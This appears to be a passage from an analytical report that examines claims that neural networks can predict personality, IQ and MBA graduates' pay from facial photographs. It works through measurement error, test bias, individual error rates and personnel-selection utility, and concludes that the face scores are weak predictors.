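Race may matter too. The original volunteers were mostly white, whereas over a third of the male graduates were not, according to software that classified them from their names and faces. Men with higher agreeableness scores went to slightly lower-ranked schools, but the association reversed when the researchers controlled for race. The agreeableness score must therefore differ systematically between racial groups, and the network may be responding to features that were rare in its training data.

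This makes the results for separate traits hard to interpret. Among men, higher extraversion scores went with higher pay and higher openness scores with lower pay, but the two scores are so closely related that the regression relies on small differences between near-duplicates. The scores may still contain some information about personality. Two scores that each explain only a few per cent of the variance in a trait can be related in almost any way, because most of the variation in both comes from something else.

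### Do employers reward character or looks?

The main alternative explanation is that the score predicts how people are treated. Interviewers, managers and clients see the same faces that the algorithm scores. If they prefer certain faces, graduates with those faces will get better jobs, and any score that captures the preferred features will predict pay, whatever the graduates' actual personalities.

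One of several answers from Guenzel and colleagues is that the scores still predicted pay after the study controlled for attractiveness, so attractiveness alone does not explain the link. But people also respond to how competent, dominant or trustworthy a face looks. A single attractiveness rating does not fully capture these impressions, and the study did not control for them.

Another answer, quoted in Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*, is that the algorithm learned to predict self-reported personality "rather than others' perceptions of personality". That describes its training correctly but does not show which features the network uses or whether people respond to them too. If people who smile readily describe themselves as agreeable, a network trained on questionnaires will learn to use signs of a smile, and so will an interviewer. Controlling for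 expression removes this cue but not others like it.

The researchers also argue that their results resemble those of older questionnaire studies. To compare them, they scaled the effects in each study so that the largest was 1. The match is fairly good for education, where conscientiousness went with better results and extraversion with worse ones in both their own data and two earlier reviews. This is the paper's best evidence that the face scores reflect personality, since there is no obvious reason why a bias towards certain faces would produce the same pattern.

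The results for pay resemble the older research less closely. Guenzel and colleagues compared only men, because the older research covered a mostly male workforce, and they describe conscientiousness and extraversion as strong predictors with or without controls for business school. With those controls, however, the effect of men's conscientiousness is 0.4 per cent per standard deviation, which is not statistically significant and no larger than the effect of neuroticism. The comparison also sets the largest effect to 1, which hides how small all the effects are.

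The size of the effects can help test the two readings. A man whose photo score for extraversion is one standard deviation higher earns 1.7 per cent more. In the original test, men's photo scores for extraversion correlated with their questionnaire scores at only 0.19. If the photo score affects pay only because it reflects the real trait, a one-standard-deviation difference in measured extraversion must be worth about 1.7 ÷ 0.19, or 9 per cent, among men of the same school, year and race. That is nearly twice what ten places in the school rankings are worth. An effect that large is possible, especially in a field such as sales, and the figure would be lower if the network were more accurate. If employers respond to the face directly, extraversion itself need not have such a large effect on pay.

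#### Matching people to jobs

In the 2026 version, released through the National Bureau of Economic Research, Guenzel and colleagues add the finding that people tended to enter occupations that value the traits their faces suggested, and earned more when they did. In the abstract, they drop their 2025 claim that the measure is suitable for wide adoption in hiring and instead warn about its growing use in screening applicants.

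Medical Xpress' *Employee-job personality match linked with higher income* (2017) describes independent research, led by Jaap Denissen of Tilburg University, in which employees whose traits were close to the ideal for their job tended to earn more. The Photo Big 5 shows the same pattern, as we would expect if it measures personality.

But people's looks could also produce this pattern. Recruiters may prefer outgoing-looking candidates for sales jobs and serious-looking ones for accounting, and clients may share these preferences. People would then end up in jobs that suit their appearance and do better there. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the researchers themselves think facial features plausibly correlate with how others perceive people, and that using them in hiring could therefore reinforce biases.

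#### What the critics say

Published criticism has focused on the method's origins. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* places the study in a line of "AI phrenology" that includes programs for detecting sexual orientation and criminality, and notes that commercial tools marketed as measuring personality have proved very unreliable. According to Briefly, Andrews and colleagues had already listed the original Kachur paper among about two dozen examples of "ML-laundered junk science".

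The comparison with phrenology is a fair warning about interpretation, because phrenologists went wrong when they inferred character from patterns in faces. But it does not refute the finding that the scores correlate with school rank, first pay and time in the first job, in a large sample and after many controls. The stronger objections are that the correlations are very weak, that the pictures were often taken after the career outcomes, and that, apart from attractiveness, the study did not measure how the graduates looked to others.

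### What data would decide?

The most direct test would use people who have taken a personality questionnaire and whose photographs date from before they were hired. Researchers would first predict pay from the questionnaire scores and then add the Photo Big 5. If the photo scores reflect measured personality, adding them should improve the prediction very little. If they still predict pay about as well as they do without the questionnaire scores, they must be picking up something else. Because questionnaires contain errors, the researchers should also collect personality ratings from colleagues or friends who know the graduates well. Judging by the February slides, Guenzel and colleagues already have surveys and photographs for 924 students, but with a sample that small they could detect only a fairly strong relation with pay.

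A second group of people, who know nothing about the graduates, could rate how competent, sociable and dominant the graduates look in the same pictures. If the photo scores no longer improve the regression's predictions once these ratings are added, looks are the better explanation. Salaries from tax or payroll records would replace the estimates.

Researchers could test whether employers react to the faces by sending out applications that are identical except for the photograph. They could do this in a country where applicants normally include one, and check whether faces with "desirable" scores get more interviews.

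It would also help to study jobs where nobody sees the worker's face and output is easy to count, such as remote data entry paid by the piece. An interviewer's or client's taste in faces cannot affect how many records someone enters correctly. If the photo scores predicted output in these jobs, with age, sex and education held constant, this would greatly strengthen the case that they reflect something about the person.

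## How much do errors in the psychological tests limit the predictions?

Programs that predict IQ or personality from faces are trained on test scores and evaluated against other test scores, and both sets contain errors. If a woman with a migraine scores 100 on an IQ test instead of her usual 108, a program that predicts 108 from her photograph is right about her, but its prediction is counted as 8 points off. A defender of these programs could therefore argue that they are more accurate than their weak correlations suggest. When the errors are random, like this one, researchers can estimate how much more accurate with a formula that is more than a century old.

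### Spearman's formula

Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904. According to Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, earlier researchers had failed to find correlations between simple mental tasks and ratings of intelligence. Spearman argued that the low figures were due more to poor measurement than to a weak underlying relation.

Classical test theory treats each observed score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the same test, whether or not the test is a valid measure of the trait.

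Let X be the score that a program assigns to a face and Y the person's test score, so that X = T + E and Y = U + F, where T and U are the true scores and E and F the errors. Spearman assumed that the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. The covariance of X and Y (the average product of their distances from their own averages) is then the same as that of T and U, because the errors are as likely to push the product up as down. But the errors do make both sets of scores more spread out. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the top of the fraction stays the same while the bottom grows:

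r(X,Y) = cov(T,U) ÷ (σX × σY) = r(T,U) × (σT ÷ σX) × (σU ÷ σY)

The reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from true scores, σT² ÷ σX², so σT ÷ σX is the square root of that reliability. The same holds for Y. This gives

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.9 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.42. Psychologists call this effect attenuation. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives a similar derivation and points out that collecting more observations does not reduce the gap.

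The formula requires an estimate of reliability. The simplest method, as *Classical Measurement Errors* explains, is to give people two equivalent versions of a test and correlate the results. Researchers can also repeat the same test later, or check how consistently people answer the questions within one test.

### Which errors may a user correct for?

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be if the test and the face score were both free of measurement error. An employer who wants to know how well a face program works should divide only by the square root of the test's reliability. The employer cares about the applicant's conscientiousness, so test errors such as a misread question should be corrected for. Errors in the face score should stay in the estimate because the employer has to act on the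 score the program actually gives.

Personnel psychologists follow the same rule. Sackett and colleagues' *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* describes "operational validity" as the correlation expected after correcting for error in the outcome and for range restriction, the narrowing of scores that occurs when, for example, a firm has data only on the people it hired. *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* (2024) uses nearly the same definition, with job-performance ratings as the outcome. Neither definition includes a correction for random error in the selection method.

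Correcting for measurement error makes a modest difference for the face network that Kachur and colleagues trained on questionnaires. Its scores had a correlation of 0.360 with men's conscientiousness, using an average of about 2.4 photographs per man. Correcting for errors in both the questionnaire and the face score would give roughly 0.40, but that is the accuracy of a score averaged over an unlimited number of photographs. With only one photograph, the same calculation gives an uncorrected correlation of about 0.34.

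Even the legitimate correction makes the predictor look better when the test is less reliable. If the questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.5, the same observed correlation of 0.36 would be corrected to 0.51. A company that reports a corrected figure should therefore also report the observed one and the reliability it assumed.

### How much difference does the correction make?

A long IQ test given by a trained examiner can reach a reliability of about 0.95. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* gives the formula that links reliability to the standard error of measurement, the typical size of an error in a score. Rearranged, the formula sets the standard error equal to the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability), which here is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 IQ points. About 95 per cent of scores fall within two standard errors of the true score, so a measured IQ of 110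 means a true score of roughly between 103 and 117.

The uncertainty in an individual's IQ score matters to the person tested but hardly affects the correlations. With a test reliability of 0.95, a perfect predictor of true scores would correlate with the observed IQs at √0.95, or 0.97. The correlation of 0.15 that Lee and colleagues found between raters' impressions and IQ is still 0.15 after correction for this measurement error.

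Shorter tests are noisier. In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) used data from people who took the UK Biobank's short fluid-intelligence test twice, and estimated its reliability at 0.64. If the 20-question test that Wei and Stillwell gave to Facebook users were equally noisy, correcting for the noise would raise their correlation from 0.27 to 0.34, and the share of variance explained from 7 to 11 per cent.

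The table shows the same calculation for the men in Kachur and colleagues' study. The third column is the square root of the reliability, which is the highest correlation with the test scores that a predictor of the true scores could reach.

| Trait | Reliability of the questionnaire | Perfect predictor | Face network | Face network, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
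| Agreeableness | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Neuroticism | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Extraversion | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Openness | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The openness scale was the least reliable, but a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of 0.84 with it for men and 0.85 for women. The network reached 0.19 and 0.14. Correcting for the scales' unreliability raises the average correlation across both sexes and all five traits from 0.24 to 0.26, and the variance explained from about 6 to 7 per cent.

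The reliability figures may be too high, because Kachur and colleagues estimated them from how consistently people answered the 15 statements for each trait. Someone in a bad mood may answer all 15 more gloomily than usual, and this method counts the mood as part of the trait. But even if the reliability were as low as 0.6, correcting for it would raise the correlation for men's conscientiousness only to 0.46, which leaves nearly four-fifths of the variance unexplained. The true correlation could be 0.8 only if the reliability were about 0.2.

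The differences between traits are also evidence against random test error as the main limit on the predictions. If it were, the network should predict neuroticism best, because the questionnaire measures that trait most reliably. But in both sexes, it predicted conscientiousness better than neuroticism.

### Training on noisy scores

Spearman's formula describes how test errors affect the measured accuracy of a finished model. Errors in the scores used for training can also make the model worse, because it may fit some of the noise. Gell and colleagues measured the combined effect in models that predict people's characteristics from brain scans. They took measures with a reliability of about 0.9, added increasing amounts of random noise, and trained new models on a hundred noisy versions at each noise level.

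With the original scores, the models explained 23 per cent of the variance in a composite measure of cognitive ability. After the researchers added random errors that lowered the scores' reliability to about 0.6, the models explained 12 per cent. Spearman's formula predicts a fall to about 15 per cent (23 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9), so the rest of the loss probably occurred because the models learned less well from the noisy scores. The results also varied with the particular errors added. At a reliability of 0.46, models of grip strength explained between 0 and 12 per cent of the variance.

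Larger samples improve predictions, but slowly when the scores are unreliable. In an analysis that used people's ages, data from 652 participants with a reliability of 0.81 gave about the same accuracy as data from some 4,450 participants with a reliability of 0.49. More reliable scores gave a smaller advantage for characteristics that were harder to predict.

These experiments used brain scans, but noise in the scores should affect a face model similarly. Kachur and colleagues had 11,202 people in their training data and used mostly reliable scales, so noise probably had little effect, except perhaps for openness. It should affect the newer version even less, because that network was trained on about 128,000 people and random errors tend to cancel out over many people. Noise is a bigger problem for an IQ model trained on about a thousand short tests, like Wei and Stillwell's.

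Noise in the inputs is a separate problem. In *Machine Learning and Psychological Research*, Jacobucci and Grimm (2020) argue that measurement error keeps machine-learning algorithms from finding nonlinear relations, and that this is why they have often failed to beat simple regression in psychology. If people with medium-sized jaws were the most extraverted, for example, poor measurements would put many large and small jaws in the middle group, flattening the peak until a straight line fitted as well as a curve. In their simulations, whether a flexible algorithm or a regression was the better choice depended on measurement quality, whatever the sample size. For face models, this argument applies more to the photographs, where lighting and camera angle distort the features, than to the questionnaires. Sharper, standardised pictures might therefore improve predictions more than better personality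 tests would.

### Errors that do not cancel out

Spearman assumed that errors are unrelated to everything else. But many errors in psychological tests are systematic and push certain people's scores in the same direction every time. Neither his formula nor a larger sample removes them.

Flattering self-description is the most familiar case. If everyone rated themselves half a point tidier than they are, no correlation would change. But some people flatter themselves more than others, and they do so on every statement and again when retested a month later. A reliability of 0.87 for conscientiousness therefore reflects stable differences in self-flattery as well as in orderliness.

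People also compare themselves with different groups when they rate themselves. A surgical nurse and a student in a shared house may be equally tidy, but the nurse may give a lower answer because the nurse's colleagues are very careful. The answers then partly reflect how tidy the people around them are.

Traits and faces also change over time. Gell and colleagues note that test manuals often estimate reliability over short intervals, and that large long-term studies find lower values. In the UK Biobank, where people repeated the tests after about two and a half years on average, the median reliability of 17 measures was 0.54. Both random error and real change lower this figure, and retesting cannot easily separate them. In a face study, the photograph and the test may also date from different times. Kachur and colleagues let people upload existing pictures, and some participants in Lee and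 colleagues' study took the IQ test about three years before they were photographed.

#### What would acquaintances say?

Ratings by relatives and colleagues correlate with self-reports at 0.30 to 0.49, which helps to show how much of a questionnaire score reflects only the person's own view. Even at 0.49, the two sources share only about a quarter of their variance. Random error explains some of the disagreement, but if both sources had a reliability of 0.85, correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.49 to 0.58. Relatives and colleagues also make mistakes, because each sees the person mainly in one setting, such as home or work.

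Nobody collected acquaintances' ratings of the people in Kachur and colleagues' data, but such ratings would help to show what the network detects. Suppose that self-reports and acquaintances' ratings measure conscientiousness equally well and correlate at 0.49 because both reflect the trait. If the network's scores also reflect the trait, they should correlate with both measures at about 0.36 for men. If the scores instead reflect everything that goes into the self-report, including vanity, their correlation with the acquaintances' ratings should fall to about 0.36 × 0.49, or 0.18. If they reflect only the vanity, that correlation should be near zero. Kachur and colleagues suggest that ratings by peers and records of behaviour could improve the predictions.

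#### Tests that work differently in different groups

A questionnaire can also favour one group over another. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues explain in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* that group comparisons are meaningful only if the scale measures the trait in the same way in each group, which is called measurement invariance. For example, a translated statement may sound harsher than the original, so equally anxious people in two countries may give different answers.

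Machine-learning researchers call the scores that a model learns to predict its "ground truth". In *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, Tay, Woo and colleagues warn that these scores may not be objectively true, and that a model trained on fallible scores will make fallible predictions. They distinguish real differences between groups from errors in measuring them. Women on average describe themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and neurotic than men, and a model that reproduces this may be picking up a real difference. The model is biased if it gives different scores to two groups with the same level of the trait, or if its predictions are more accurate for one group.

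*Predicting psychological constructs from biased measurements*, a simulation study, tested what happens when the training scores lack measurement invariance. Models trained on ordinary scores reproduced the bias in their predictions. A statistical method for aligning the groups' scores before training improved the predictions, but only under certain conditions.

A face model trained on scores from a biased test can harm people whom the test itself would have treated fairly. Suppose an IQ test contains so much vocabulary that it underestimates recent immigrants by eight points. A model trained on these scores can learn to predict lower scores for people who look like the immigrants. It will then also underestimate their grandchildren, who grew up speaking the language and whom the test would not have underestimated.

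Checking the model on new people does not reveal bias in the psychological test if they took the same test. The bias will then raise the model's measured accuracy.

### When the photograph and the questionnaire share an error

Spearman's derivation assumes that errors in X and Y are unrelated, in which case they can only weaken a correlation. Related errors can strengthen a correlation or create one where none exists. The network trained by Kachur and colleagues could have this problem because the same people supplied both the photographs and the questionnaire answers.

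People who want to make a good impression may choose a flattering, well-lit photograph and also give the more admirable answers on a questionnaire. Suppose this wish accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in conscientiousness scores, is unrelated to conscientiousness itself, and correlates at 0.5 with the network's scores because it shows in the photographs. The network's scores will then correlate with the questionnaire scores at √0.20 × 0.5, or 0.22, even if conscientiousness itself cannot be detected in photographs. This is close to the average of 0.24 that Kachur and colleagues reported. Correcting for attenuation would increase the error by raising the spurious 0.22 to about 0.24.

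Those figures are invented to show how large the effect could be, and nobody has measured the real ones. Kachur and colleagues accept that people share photographs partly to signal what kind of person they are, and describe a self-chosen picture as a "behavioural act" that may contain cues besides facial features. Their screening of the photographs probably removed some of these cues.

A polished photograph can also be real evidence of a trait, since orderliness may lead someone to take more trouble over it. The polish is a shared error only when it reflects a wish to impress that has little to do with how the person usually behaves.

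IQ tests are less vulnerable than personality questionnaires to people trying to look good, since wanting to look clever does not produce correct answers. Effort can still affect both the score and the photograph, because a participant who takes the study seriously may concentrate harder on the test and sit up straighter for the camera.

### Is the face score reliable enough for decisions about one person?

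The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Psychological Association and two other organisations, require more precision as the consequences of a decision grow. A common rule of thumb, usually traced to the psychologist Jum Nunnally, is that a score should have a reliability of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, when it is used to make an important decision about an individual.

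An IQ score from a test with a reliability of 0.90 has a standard error of 4.7 points. If the reliability were 0.71, as it is for the men's openness scale, the standard error would be about 8 points. Of the five scales that Kachur and colleagues used, only neuroticism meets the 0.90 standard. By that standard, even the questionnaire itself would be a doubtful basis for hiring someone.

A single reliability figure describes a test as a whole, but most tests measure some people more precisely than others. A test with few very hard questions, for instance, does not distinguish well between the cleverest people. Item response theory, a family of models that estimate a person's level of a trait from their answers and the difficulty of each question, can show how precise a test is at each level. NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook from the American National Council on Measurement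 in Education, notes that testing organisations now commonly report reliability this way.

The 0.90 rule is easy to misapply to face programs because their scores can be consistent without being correct. Averaging two or three photographs of the same man would raise the reliability of the network's scores above 0.90, and a company could truthfully advertise that figure even if the scores were wrong.

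A better comparison uses the share of variance in each score that comes from the trait. By the estimates above, true scores for conscientiousness account for about 87 per cent of the variance in the men's questionnaire scores and about 15 per cent (0.386 squared) of the variance in the network's scores. The 15 per cent is the network's best result, and it assumes that the questionnaire has no systematic error.

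### Do the tests measure intelligence and personality?

Psychologists disagree about whether IQ tests measure intelligence and Big Five questionnaires measure personality, though this report has so far assumed that they roughly do. Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and explained this by a general intelligence, called g, that contributes to all of them. According to Revelle, critics including Louis Thurstone showed that tests also fall into groups, such as verbal or spatial ones, which they called primary mental abilities. Many researchers now combine the two views in a hierarchy, with general ability above the narrower ones.

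The choice of test therefore matters when a program predicts IQ from faces. Qin and colleagues, like Wei and Stillwell, used only visual-pattern questions, while the other main studies used batteries that included verbal questions. If facial appearance were related to vocabulary, perhaps through family background, but not to pattern-solving, the two kinds of study would give different results even though both appear to measure the relationship between faces and IQ.

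*What are we really measuring?* poses a more basic challenge to the Big Five, arguing that the results of personality questionnaires depend on the wording of the statements as much as on the people who answer them. Language models can predict from the wording alone which statements people will answer alike. People give similar answers to "I am talkative" and "I enjoy conversation" partly because the two statements mean nearly the same thing. A scale made of such similar statements will look very reliable because its consistency comes from the wording.

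This is a serious objection to treating the five traits as discoveries about the mind, and it gives another reason to suspect that the reliability figures are too high. The wording may explain why people who call themselves talkative also say they enjoy conversation, but it cannot explain why one person agrees with both statements and another with neither. Relatives and colleagues also partly agree with people's own answers, so the scores do contain some information about individuals.

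Some statements in Kachur and colleagues' own questionnaire contributed almost nothing to measuring the intended trait. In their statistical model of the answers, the link between a statement and its trait ranged in strength from 0.14 to 0.87, where 1 is the strongest possible, and averaged 0.51.

*The Inversion Problem* describes how algorithms often predict something other than what their builders want to know. A recommender system, for example, predicts clicks rather than what users like. A face model trained on questionnaires predicts how people describe themselves, but an employer wants to know how they will work. Training on supervisors' ratings would bring the prediction closer to what the employer wants, but supervisors see the same faces the model is given, so their prejudices about looks would affect the ratings.

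## How often would such a prediction be wrong about a person?

Correcting for errors in the tests barely changes the correlations, so it is reasonable to use the observed figures to estimate how often a face program would misjudge someone. Human raters' impressions of intelligence correlated with IQ at 0.15. The network's personality predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.24 on average, and at 0.36 for its best result, men's conscientiousness.

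Turning a correlation into an error rate requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed, usually the bivariate normal model. In this model, face scores and trait scores each follow a bell curve. Trait scores among people with the same face score also follow a bell curve, which is equally wide for every face score. IQ tests are designed to produce roughly normal scores, and the scales used by Kachur and colleagues were approximately normal too. The model may fit less well at the extremes, where there are few people to check it against.

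### The range around one person's score

Let x be a person's face score, in standard deviations above or below the average. Under the model, people with that face score have an average trait score of r × x standard deviations, and the standard deviation of their trait scores is √(1 − r²). For IQ, the best estimate is therefore 100 + 15 × r × x.

Without a photograph, the best guess of anyone's IQ is 100, and 95 per cent of people fall within 1.96 × 15 = 29.4 points of it. With a photograph and r = 0.15, the standard deviation around the estimate is 15 × √(1 − 0.0225) = 14.83, so 95 per cent of people fall within 29.1 points of their estimate. The photograph narrows the range by a third of a point at each end.

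A woman whose face score is two standard deviations above the average scores higher than about 98 per cent of people. If the correlation between face score and IQ is 0.15, her estimated IQ is 100 + 15 × 0.15 × 2 = 104.5, with a 95 per cent prediction range of about 75 to 134. The chance that her IQ is below 100 is 38 per cent.

### Comparing two people

Ranking two people is easier than estimating a score, and a weak predictor looks more useful at it. When one randomly chosen person's scores are subtracted from another's, the differences in face score and trait score also follow the bivariate normal model, with the same r. The program ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign.

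The probability follows from a little geometry. The two differences can be built from two independent normal variables, which define a random point on a plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. One line through the centre separates positive from negative differences in face score, and another does the same for the trait. The angle between the lines is arccos(r). The signs disagree when the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, which happens with probability arccos(r) ÷ π. The probability of a correct ranking is the remainder:

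P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With r = 0 the lines are at right angles and the program is wrong half the time. With r = 0.15 the angle is 81.4 degrees out of 180, so the program is wrong 45 per cent of the time. Kachur and colleagues' figure of 58 per cent correct for their average correlation agrees with the formula.

The table gives the error rates for each correlation. It gives the range for personality scores on the IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15. For comparison, the last row shows how well one sitting of a long IQ test with a reliability of 0.95 predicts the score on a second sitting.

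| Correlation | 95% range, in points | Pairs ranked correctly | Share of the predicted top tenth who belong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | ±29.4 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.15 | ±29.1 | 55% | 15% |
| 0.24 | ±28.5 | 58% | 19% |
| 0.36 | ±27.4 | 62% | 25% |
| 0.95 (IQ retest) | ±9.2 | 90% | 78% |

### Putting people in categories

The last column matters most when someone uses the scores to sort people. Suppose a program tries to find the 100 people with the highest IQs in a group of 1,000 by picking the 100 with the highest face scores. With r = 0.15, it picks 15 of them correctly. The other 85 picks are false positives, and the 85 high-IQ people it misses are false negatives. Even with r = 0.36, three-quarters of the people picked are not among the 100 with the highest IQs.

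Overall accuracy is a poor guide when few people have the characteristic being predicted. The program's owner could still claim 83 per cent accuracy, because the program correctly picks 15 people and correctly leaves out 815. But random picking would be 82 per cent accurate, and a program that put nobody in the top tenth would be 90 per cent accurate.

How far a positive result can be trusted also depends on the base rate, the share of people who are actually in the category. With r = 0.24, 58 per cent of the people a program places in the top half belong there. The figure falls to 19 per cent for the top tenth and 4 per cent for the top hundredth. Although 4 per cent is four times the chance rate, 96 per cent of the people placed in the top hundredth are in the wrong category.

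A school system might want to find children with an IQ of at least 130, who make up about 2.3 per cent of the population. If it photographed 10,000 children and invited the 1,000 with the highest face scores to a special programme, about 40 of those invited would have an IQ that high, assuming r = 0.15. The other 960 or so would not, and about 188 of the 228 children who did have an IQ of at least 130 would not be invited.

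### Why the published errors look so large

Kachur and colleagues report that their network's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 1.13 to 1.31 standard deviations, depending on the trait and the sex. Assigning everyone the average score would give an error of exactly 1 standard deviation, so by this measure the network did worse than a guess that ignores the photograph, even though its predictions correlated with the test scores.

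This is because the researchers calculated the error after converting both the predictions and the test scores to standard deviations. This made the predictions as spread out as the scores, which is far too much for a weak predictor. When both variables have a variance of 1, the average squared difference between them is 1 + 1 − 2r, so the root-mean-square error is √(2 − 2r). For men's conscientiousness, that is √(2 − 0.72), or 1.13. The formula reproduces all ten published errors to within about 0.002.

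Multiplying each standardised prediction by r pulls it towards the average and gives the most accurate estimates. The error then falls to √(1 − r²), which is 0.93 for men's conscientiousness and 0.99 for women's openness, the trait with the lowest correlation. The network can therefore beat the constant guess, but only by 1 to 7 per cent. Without this shrinkage, a predictor beats the constant guess only if its correlation is above 0.5. Kachur and colleagues instead compared the network with random predictions, whose errors were between 1.34 and 1.45, which makes the network look better than it is.

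A product that shows people their face scores without shrinking them toward the average will exaggerate how far people differ from the average. A man whose face score for conscientiousness is two standard deviations above the average might read that he is more conscientious than 98 per cent of men. With a correlation of 0.36, the best estimate of his conscientiousness is 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 standard deviations above the average, which is higher than about 76 per cent of men, and there is a 22 per cent chance that he is below average.

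### What an organisation could still gain

An employer who hires hundreds of people may not need to be right about each of them. People in the top tenth by face score average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on that score. *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to a statistical package for personnel selection, describes Naylor and Shine's 1965 rule that the expected gain in the outcome is this figure multiplied by the correlation. The gain is 0.42 standard deviations of the trait with r = 0.24, and 0.26 standard deviations, or 3.9 IQ points, with r = 0.15. Choosing the top tenth with an IQ test would raise the average measured IQ by 26 points.

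Choosing people with high face scores reliably yields a higher average trait score only in large groups. With r = 0.24, one person from the top tenth of face scores has a higher trait score than a randomly chosen person about 62 per cent of the time. Ten people from the top tenth have a higher average than ten random people about 83 per cent of the time, and for groups of a hundred the figure is over 99 per cent. The errors for individuals are just as large in a bigger group, but they largely cancel out in the average.

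#### The Taylor-Russell tables

Many employers care less about averages than about how many of their hires will do the job adequately. In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that give the share of hires who succeed for a given base rate (here, the share of all applicants who would succeed), selection ratio (the share of applicants hired) and correlation between the selection score and performance.

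*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, from the same package, works through a case in which half the applicants would succeed, the employer hires a fifth of all applicants and the correlation is 0.35. Of the 200 people hired from 1,000 applicants, 139 succeed and 61 fail, so the success rate is 70 per cent instead of 50. But 361 of the 800 rejected applicants would also have succeeded, and the employer never learns about them.

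The benefit depends heavily on the base rate. If 90 per cent of applicants would succeed anyway, the same test raises the success rate only to 97 per cent.

Base rates can also differ between groups. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another would succeed, and the employer hires the top fifth of each by a score that correlates with performance at 0.24. About 73 per cent of those hired from the first group would succeed, and 59 per cent from the second, so the gap narrows only from 15 points to about 14. With two strong tests, each correlating with performance at 0.7, the guide gives success rates of 97 and 91 per cent for groups with these base rates. A weak score therefore produces many more false positives in the group with the lower base rate, even if it is equally valid for both.

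#### Putting a price on the gain

Hubert Brogden, and later Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, expressed the gain in money:

gain = N × T × r × SDy × z − C

N is the number of people hired, T the years they stay, r the correlation between the score and job performance, SDy the standard deviation of the yearly value of employees' work, z the average selection score of those hired, in standard deviations, and C the cost of the selection procedure.

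*Continuous and monetary utility* gives the example of an employer who hires the top fifth of applicants, 100 people, for three years. With r = 0.35 and an SDy of $50,000, the gain is 100 × 3 × 0.35 × 50,000 × 1.40, or about $7.35 million, against a testing cost of $75,000. Because the gain is proportional to r, even a very weak score seems to pay for itself if it costs almost nothing. Kachur and colleagues make a similar argument when they recommend their method for settings where speed matters more than accuracy.

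The dollar figures are uncertain. Different ways of estimating SDy can give results that differ by a factor of two or more, and the estimated gain changes in proportion. The formula also compares the new score with hiring at random, which few employers do. The guide cites Sturman's argument that the comparison should be with the employer's existing method. If that method correlates with performance at 0.20, the estimated gain in the example falls from $7.3 million to $3.1 million.

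### From the trait to the job

The r in these formulas is the correlation with job performance, but the face studies measured correlations with test scores. If a face score is related to performance only because it reflects conscientiousness, then its correlation with performance is its correlation with conscientiousness multiplied by the correlation between conscientiousness and performance, which makes it weaker than either.

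Conscientiousness questionnaires correlate with job performance at about 0.2. Multiplying this by the network's best result, 0.36, gives an estimated correlation of 0.07 between its predictions and job performance. Random error in the questionnaire lowers both correlations, but correcting for it would raise the estimate only to about 0.09. For intelligence, the estimate is 0.03, the product of a 0.15 correlation between the predictions and IQ and a 0.22 correlation between ability tests and job performance.

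With a correlation of 0.07, a program would correctly predict which of two applicants will perform better 52 per cent of the time. In the Taylor-Russell example, hiring the top fifth would raise the success rate from 50 to 54 per cent. In the money example, the gain over random hiring would be about $1.5 million. But an employer who dropped an existing method with a correlation of 0.20 in favour of the face score would lose about $2.7 million. Adding the face score to the existing method would gain about $250,000 if the two are unrelated, but they probably overlap because an interviewer has already seen the applicant's face.

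The multiplication assumes that conscientiousness is the only link between face scores and job performance. If customers or supervisors also respond to looks, the true correlation could be higher than 0.07, but the increase would not come from the applicant's conscientiousness. Only a study that compares face scores with job performance could measure the true correlation.

### How ordinary selection methods compare

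Employers already have better predictors. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-examined decades of research and concluded that selection methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* explains that earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. They took the size of the correction from studies of job applicants and applied it to studies of existing employees, which make up about 80 per cent of the research and usually need little correction.

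The estimated correlation between ability tests and job performance fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, had the highest estimate, at 0.42. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) then looked only at studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

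The table converts these estimates into the same types of error rate as before. The last column assumes that the employer hires a fifth of all applicants and that half of all applicants would succeed.

| Method | Correlation with job performance | Pairs ranked correctly | Hires who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face score, through conscientiousness | 0.07 | 52% | 54% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% | 61% |
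| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.21 | 57% | 62% |
| Ability test | 0.22 | 57% | 62% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% | 74% |

Face scores improve on a random choice much less than ordinary hiring methods do. Both are often wrong about individuals, and even the best ordinary method gets more than a third of pairs wrong. Whether such error rates are morally acceptable is a separate question.

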